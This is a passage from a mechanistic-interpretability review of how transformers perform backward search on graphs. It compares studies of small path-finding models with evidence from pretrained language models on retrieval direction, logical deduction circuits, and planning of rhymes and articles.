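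The models could also rely on memory, because every prompt contained part of one fixed background graph. When prompted with a single node, a trained model could name that node's neighbours in the background graph. In a test with a 50-node background graph, some predicted paths existed in the background graph but not in the prompt. A trace with the right edges may therefore combine edges from the prompt with memorised ones. Randomly renumbering the nodes for every graph, as Cohen and colleagues did, would prevent this.

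### Possible reasons for the differences

The models differ in several ways at once:

| Model | Layers | Causal mask | Training graphs | Reported method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model | 6 | Yes | New binary trees, one predecessor per node | Backward chaining |
| Huang and colleagues, reduced model | 2 | Yes | New stars, one predecessor per node | One backward step |
| Saparov and colleagues | 6 | No | New directed graphs, often several predecessors | Path merging, direction open |
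| Cohen and colleagues | 2 | Yes | New undirected graphs | Distances between edges |
| Dai and colleagues | 5 | Yes | Parts of one fixed graph | Edge merging and memory |

Graph type is a plausible reason. Clear backward search appears in the two models trained on graphs where each node has at most one predecessor. Ma and Sojoudi, whose models learn depth-first search, point out that trees have at most one path between any two nodes, which leaves little need for real search. But the models in the table also differ in mask, depth and prompt format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of graph type. Having no mask could matter a great deal for path merging, because it lets every position collect information from the whole edge list.

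Saparov and colleagues trained separate models with the same architecture on random, balanced and star graphs. The model trained on star graphs was between 92% and 100% accurate on balanced graphs, but only 65% accurate on random ones. They did not reconstruct this model's computation, although it would be the most likely of the three to use backward chaining. Their experiment shows that the training graphs affect what a model can solve, but not whether training on star graphs produces a different algorithm.

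The clearest evidence that data can change the algorithm a transformer learns comes from a related task without a start or goal. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected. A two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. It failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains, even though two layers are enough to handle chains of that length.

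They explain the failure with a simplified, disentangled transformer. This model can either combine short connections into longer ones or predict that two nodes are connected when both have many neighbours. With the first method, each layer triples the distance that the model can cover. Two nodes can match if their sets of nearby nodes overlap, and one can then copy the other's set. If each set extends *r* edges, the match spans up to 2*r* edges and the copied set adds another *r*. With *L* layers, the model can cover 3<sup>*L*</sup> edges.

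When many connected pairs in the training data are further apart than this, the model can reduce its loss on them only by guessing. Ye and colleagues therefore trained the standard two-layer transformer only on graphs whose connected nodes were at most nine edges apart. The same architecture then solved the two-chain graphs.

This may also apply to the tree model, whose shortcut for long paths could come from training on paths too long for a single climb. Training it only on paths of up to five edges would test this.

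Depth has received less attention. Ye and colleagues found that two-layer disentangled models were reliable up to nine edges and three-layer ones up to 27, as their theory predicts. However, they used larger graphs for the deeper models, and models of both depths used the same method. Cohen and colleagues found that one layer was not enough for shortest paths. They contrast their two-layer models with the six-layer tree model and leave the relation between depth and algorithm as a question for future work. None of these studies trains models of different depths on the same path-finding graphs and then reverse-engineers each one.

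Huang and colleagues varied the training objective, but their graph experiments used only stars and trees. Training Cohen and colleagues' models on their original undirected graphs, but with multi-token prediction, would show whether this objective favours backward search in general or only on graphs whose shape already favours it.

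## Evidence from pretrained language models

The path-finding models discussed so far all learned from graphs or paths. A language model trained on ordinary text has less reason to learn a backward search through an edge list, but it could still learn the component steps. These are to look up what came before a token, carry a goal to the position where the model makes a prediction, and use that goal to determine an earlier word. Researchers have found versions of all three steps in pretrained models, mostly in separate experiments on different tasks.

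### Retrieving the token on the left or right

Veitsman and colleagues tested the first step in Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion). In their retrieval task, the model must name the character to the left or right of a query character in a random string. They tested both directions on the same strings, with 1,500 strings at each length of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 characters, and repeated this with three random seeds.

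Every model retrieved the character on the right more accurately than the one on the left, at every length and with every prompt template. Accuracy on the left was higher in the larger and instruction-tuned models, but a clear gap remained. The gap also appeared when the prompt contained only worked examples, so how the models process the words "left" and "right" cannot explain it.

The models also copied whole strings more accurately forward than backward. A more practical test used lists of 10 to 25 changes to a software project, ordered from newest to oldest. The Llama models reproduced the list almost perfectly in the same order but did worse when reversing it. The Qwen models could hardly do this task.

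The models struggled in both directions when the query character occurred several times and they had to use its first or last occurrence. The edge list of a star graph requires look-ups of both unique and repeated items, because the goal appears once but each intermediate node appears twice, so a model that can take the first backward step may fail at the next one.

### Why the architecture does not explain the gap

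Veitsman and colleagues analysed the tasks in C-RASP[pos], a small programming language for computations that transformers can perform on inputs of any length. An earlier theorem shows that, under an idealised form of training, transformers that learn a task expressible in this language will also solve it on longer inputs. For a query character *q* that occurs once, the retrieval program has three steps:

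1. At each position, record the preceding character.
2. Find which pairs of neighbouring characters occur in the string.
3. To retrieve the character on the right, return the *a* for which the pair *qa* occurs. To retrieve the one on the left, return the *a* for which *aq* occurs.

The first two steps are the same in both directions, just as induction and anti-induction can share a previous-token head. The researchers prove that, for every retrieval and copying task they study, the language can express either both directions or neither. For example, it can express retrieval from the first occurrence of a repeated character in both directions, but it can't express retrieval from the last occurrence in either direction.

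One program in the proof needs a correction. It should return only the character to the left of the first *r*, which is 8 in c8r5r5r3r6r0, but it also accepts 5, 3 and 6 because it checks whether the neighbouring character is appearing for the first time. Checking this for *r* instead fixes the program, so the symmetry result still holds.

The proof does not show that both directions are equally easy to learn. The researchers also trained small transformers from scratch on strings of up to 50 characters, and the models retrieved characters perfectly in both directions on strings of up to 150. But the researchers report only runs in which the model had already mastered the training lengths, so the experiment does not compare how often or how quickly training succeeds in each direction.

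### What fine-tuning changes

To find out whether a pretrained model could learn both directions, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on one task at a time, training it on strings of up to 100 characters and testing it on strings of 101 to 200. The model was perfect in both directions at retrieval with a unique query character and at copying strings without repeated characters. It remained unreliable on longer strings for the tasks that C-RASP[pos] cannot express, but the difference between directions largely disappeared there too.

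The researchers conclude that the gap comes from pretraining. They suggest that induction is more useful than anti-induction for ordinary text, so training produces more and stronger induction heads. This is plausible because next-token prediction directly rewards a model for continuing a phrase it has seen before. However, they did not examine the training text or fine-tune the Llama and Qwen models in which they measured the retrieval gap. The result shows that one pretrained model can learn both directions, so an architectural limit is unlikely to explain the gap in the others.

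### Blocking one direction at a time

Attention measurements support this explanation. Fine-tuning on forward copying strengthened induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened anti-induction heads. Veitsman and colleagues then used path patching to remove each mechanism, with these results:

| Mechanism removed | Forward copying | Backward copying |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fails | Little or no effect |
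| Anti-induction | Little or no effect | Fails |

The pattern was the same before and after fine-tuning. In the fine-tuned models, removing the mechanism that a task required reduced accuracy to zero, while removing the other mechanism had no effect.

Removing anti-induction damages backward copying, while removing induction damages forward copying and spares backward copying. The two tasks must therefore depend on different connections. The first result alone would not show this, because backward copying is harder for pretrained models and any disruption might affect it more. But a general loss of ability cannot explain why removing induction damages only the easier task. Among the experiments on pretrained models discussed here, these removals separate the two mechanisms most clearly.

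The intervention blocks a particular flow of information in all attention heads at once, so it separates two functions but does not show that different groups of heads perform them. One head could contribute to both kinds of copying through different connections.

Retrieving a predecessor is also much simpler than planning from a goal. In the retrieval task, the model searches from the character it has just read, and the predecessor is the answer. In backward copying, each character the model writes becomes the next one to search for. This resembles the star-graph task with the path written in reverse, a version that models can learn through ordinary next-token training. To plan a forward path, however, the model has to retrieve the goal from elsewhere in the prompt, hold intermediate results without writing them out, and use them to choose the first move.

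### From a question to the relevant rule

Logic problems require more of these steps, because a question names a conclusion and the model has to find what supports it. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B on short problems such as this one:

- **Rules:** C follows from A or B, and E follows from D.
- **Facts:** A and D are true, but B is false.
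- **Question:** is C true?

Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to write a short proof. Here the proof starts with "A is true", so the model has to find the right rule and fact before it writes the first token. If the question asks about E instead, the first token should be D. The researchers ran the model on both questions and swapped activations between the runs to see which attention heads changed the answer from one token to the other.

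In Gemma-2-9B they identified 13 heads, which they divided into four groups. They then let only these heads work normally from the question onward and fixed all the others to their activations from the run with the other question. The model kept 94% of its usual preference for the correct token. With none of the 13 working normally, the score was −1, which means that the model preferred the other token just as strongly. The table gives the main target of one typical head from each group and the score when the researchers left out the whole group:

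| Group | Main target of a typical head | Score without the group |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | The queried variable at the end of its rule | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | The queried variable in the question | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | The relevant fact | 0.17 |
| Decision | The correct variable in the facts | −1.11 |

Information appears to flow from the question to the rule and then to the fact. The rule-locating head placed more than 85% of its attention on the end of the correct rule. Replacing the keys in the rules with keys from a prompt that listed the rules in the opposite order had the largest effect in the rule-locating heads, which supports the claim that these heads use the queried variable to search the rules.

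The rule "D implies E" resembles an edge from D to E. To answer a question about E, Gemma-2-9B finds E at the end of the rule, where the causal mask allows the model to store information about D. This is close to the backward step in the reverse reasoning circuit, but the order of operations differs. Gemma-2-9B finds the rule from the position of the queried variable, then moves the result to the answer position. The reverse reasoning circuit first moves the goal to the answer position and searches from there. In this respect, Gemma-2-9B's rule search is more like anti-induction, since it starts from the token at the current position.

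Hong and colleagues rely mainly on attention patterns and the effects of swapping activations, and do not establish whether the rule-locating heads pass on D itself or some other information that helps later heads find the fact. The problems also need only one rule, so the model never has to repeat the backward step.

The larger Gemma model has similar groups of heads, but some of its fact-processing heads affect the answer directly rather than through the decision heads. In a three-layer transformer trained only on these problems, the second layer already contains part of the answer, and the stages of the work are less distinct. The pretrained models do little of the work until they have read the question. A pretrained model may therefore use a different mechanism for a task than a small model trained only on that task.

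### What the order of the layers shows

A later study by Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, seems at first to find the opposite order. They tested Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on problems that cover 11 kinds of logical rule and require one or two steps. In one prompt, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model must give the value of C.

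The researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average, layer by layer. Replacing the facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers, and the question in late layers. This order across layers stayed the same when they put the expression before the facts, so it does not simply follow the layout of the prompt.

This order does not show that the model reasons forward from the facts. The model predicts the answer at the last position, which belongs to the question, so any algorithm it uses has to move information there from the rest of the prompt. In the final layer, changing any other position can no longer affect the answer. A backward search would also depend on the facts in earlier layers, before heads copied them to the question's position.

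The researchers' analysis of individual heads is more relevant to backward search. They found heads in the middle and late layers that attend from the question or the expression back to the truth values in the facts. When they replaced the outputs of 64 of these heads with averages in Qwen3-14B, with the facts listed first, the difference in probability between the correct and incorrect answers fell by 0.74. Doing the same to 64 heads that fit none of their categories raised it by 0.04.

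Results were less clear in the other model families. In Llama, removing just eight heads lowered accuracy to about the same level whichever category they came from, and removing more made little further difference. In Mistral, removing unrelated heads also seriously reduced accuracy. Chen and colleagues analysed only problems that each model could solve in both the original and the altered version, which was about three quarters of the set for Qwen3 but only 35% to 40% for Llama and Mistral.

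They also found that the fact positions stayed important in later layers when the problems were harder, with an average correlation of 0.45 across models and prompt orders. A model may therefore keep using the facts when it cannot finish the problem in one pass. This would involve looking back through the prompt, but the result does not show that the model moves from a conclusion to its premise and then to an earlier premise.

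### Heads that choose each inference step

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied longer deductions in which the model writes out every step. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-8B and phi-4. At each step, the model chooses one or more known facts, decides whether it has enough of them, and chooses a rule to apply. The models were least certain at these three decisions, while most other tokens were easy to predict.

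For each decision, the researchers made pairs of prompts that called for different choices and copied the outputs of selected attention heads from one run into the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying 30 of the 1,024 heads (about 3%) restored nearly all of the original preference for the decisions that choose a fact or a rule. For the decision to stop choosing facts, the same share of heads restored roughly 60% to 85%. The other models gave similar results.

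Nguyen and colleagues also set the outputs of the most important heads for all three decisions to zero, again about 3% of the total. The models then completed almost none of the inference steps correctly, though they still produced text in the right format. Removing the same number of random heads did much less harm. Removing the important heads also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, although by less, so these heads are not used only for logic.

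In these deductions, the model reasons forward from the known facts, adding conclusions until it reaches the one in question, because the worked examples do the same. The examples can even specify the search order, such as exploring all the nearest conclusions before more distant ones. A model that follows this procedure does not need to start from the goal.

The experiments also don't show how the goal affects each choice. The researchers changed the facts, the rules, the fact already chosen for the current step and the search order in the examples, but not the conclusion the model had to test. Changing that conclusion while keeping the facts and rules fixed would show whether the same heads use it to select which fact to try first.

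### Planning the end of a rhyming line

Rhyming poetry gives a clearer case of a later word influencing earlier ones. In 2025, Anthropic reported on how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ends in "rabbit". The model could choose that word only when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it first and write a line that leads up to it.

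*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic's researchers used a transcoder to break the model's activations into features, units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

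*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) separates two claims in this account. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead naturally to the future word. As the paper describes the Anthropic experiment, changing the planned word also changed the words before it, which is evidence for both kinds of planning.

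The rhyme experiment resembles path-finding because the end influences the steps that lead to it. However, the prompt does not name the goal. The first line limits which words will rhyme, but Claude has to choose "rabbit" as the end of the second line. The prompt also does not list the words that can precede "rabbit", whereas a goal in a star graph has exactly one predecessor. Claude has to compose a suitable line, so the reverse reasoning circuit's look-up would not be enough.

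The Anthropic researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other lines, they could not tell whether the model had failed to plan or their transcoder had missed the plan. The experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

### Planning one word ahead

A simpler test uses English articles. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an" if it is going to output "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always produced "a", while the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

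The researchers found features for the planned noun at the position just before the article. Setting them to zero made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making the same features five times stronger raised the probability of "an". Much of this effect disappeared when the researchers kept all other features fixed, so the noun features work partly by activating other features that make the correct article more likely.

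*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in question answering. The researchers added vectors to the activations to push models toward nouns that need a different article. In all 23 models, this also changed how often the model chose "a" or "an" before the noun. These experiments show that a likely answer can influence the word before it. But the added vectors may activate a connection that the model seldom uses on its own, so the experiments do not show that all 23 models normally plan the noun in advance.

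The article task is perhaps the closest that ordinary text comes to predicting a goal's predecessor, because the noun determines the article before it. But the rule connecting them is part of what the model has learned about English, so the model does not have to find the connection in a list and follow it backward.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to learn this kind of planning, as Bachmann and Nagarajan argued for star graphs. If the model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", it still receives "an" as its next input.

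### Attempts to find rhyme planning in open models

The same Qwen3 models showed much weaker planning when they wrote couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed its rhyme features at the end of the first line, about 40% of its second lines ended in the new rhyme, which is evidence of forward planning.

They also tested whether the words before the rhyme had changed in a way that helped the model reach it. They removed the last word from each line and asked the model to complete it while still pushing it toward the new rhyme. The model found a suitable word about equally often whether the earlier words came from the altered run or the original one, so the changes to those words had not made the new rhyme easier to reach. In a typical case, the model attended to the first line only when the second line was almost finished.

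In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for planning at the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the activation there. They then replaced that activation with one from a prompt with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of its lines at the most effective layer. The other models rarely switched, although replacing the activation at the last word of the first line usually made them do so.

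The result illustrates the difference between information a probe can read and information the model uses. It also resembles the first step of the reverse reasoning circuit. Five heads in Gemma-3-27B carry information from the last word of the first line to the line break, and three of them place at least 95% of their attention on that word. Replacing only the information these five heads carry changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

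However, these heads carry information about a rhyme, not necessarily about a particular final word. Ma and Rui measured whether the new line had the right rhyme, but not whether its earlier words led up to it. The percentages are also quite uncertain because they come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each pair. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%.

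Jacopin tried to reproduce the steering experiment in four smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding the feature for a new word at the line break strongly affected the next word but did not change the rhyme. In one version of the test on Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases. The feature seemed to make the models write the word immediately instead of working toward it as a goal.

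Features from one transcoder might miss the plan, so Jacopin also replaced the full activation at the line break, at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the activation from a poem that was identical except for its rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This rules out a large effect at that position in Gemma 2 2B, but it does not contradict the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model.

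The open-model results show that a model can write rhymes without planning them at the line break, and that size alone does not determine whether a model plans there. Llama-3.1-70B showed no sign of using the line break, while the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did. None of these experiments repeats the original one on Claude, whose weights are not public.

### A direct test

None of these studies tests for a complete goal-to-predecessor circuit in a large pretrained model. The retrieval experiments isolate the backward look-up but don't include a separate goal. The logic experiments come closer, since the question leads the model to a rule and then to a fact, but they don't show repeated search. The rhyme experiments show that a future word affects earlier ones, but they don't include a list of connections to search.

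A small change to the problems in *A Implies B* would bring them much closer to path-finding. The rules could form two separate chains, such as "A implies B, B implies C" and "D implies E, E implies F", and be listed in shuffled order. Given that A and D are true, the model would be asked about C or F and would have to start its proof with the first variable in the correct chain. To answer a question about C by working backward, it would have to find B and then A.

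Changing the question from C to F should then change the answer from A to D. As with star graphs, that alone would not reveal the direction of the search. The researchers would need to find where the model represents B and replace it with E from the other chain. If the model is searching backward from C, it should continue to D instead of A. The same replacement should work on chains with different variables and rule orders. The model should also reach the variables nearest the question in earlier layers than those further away.
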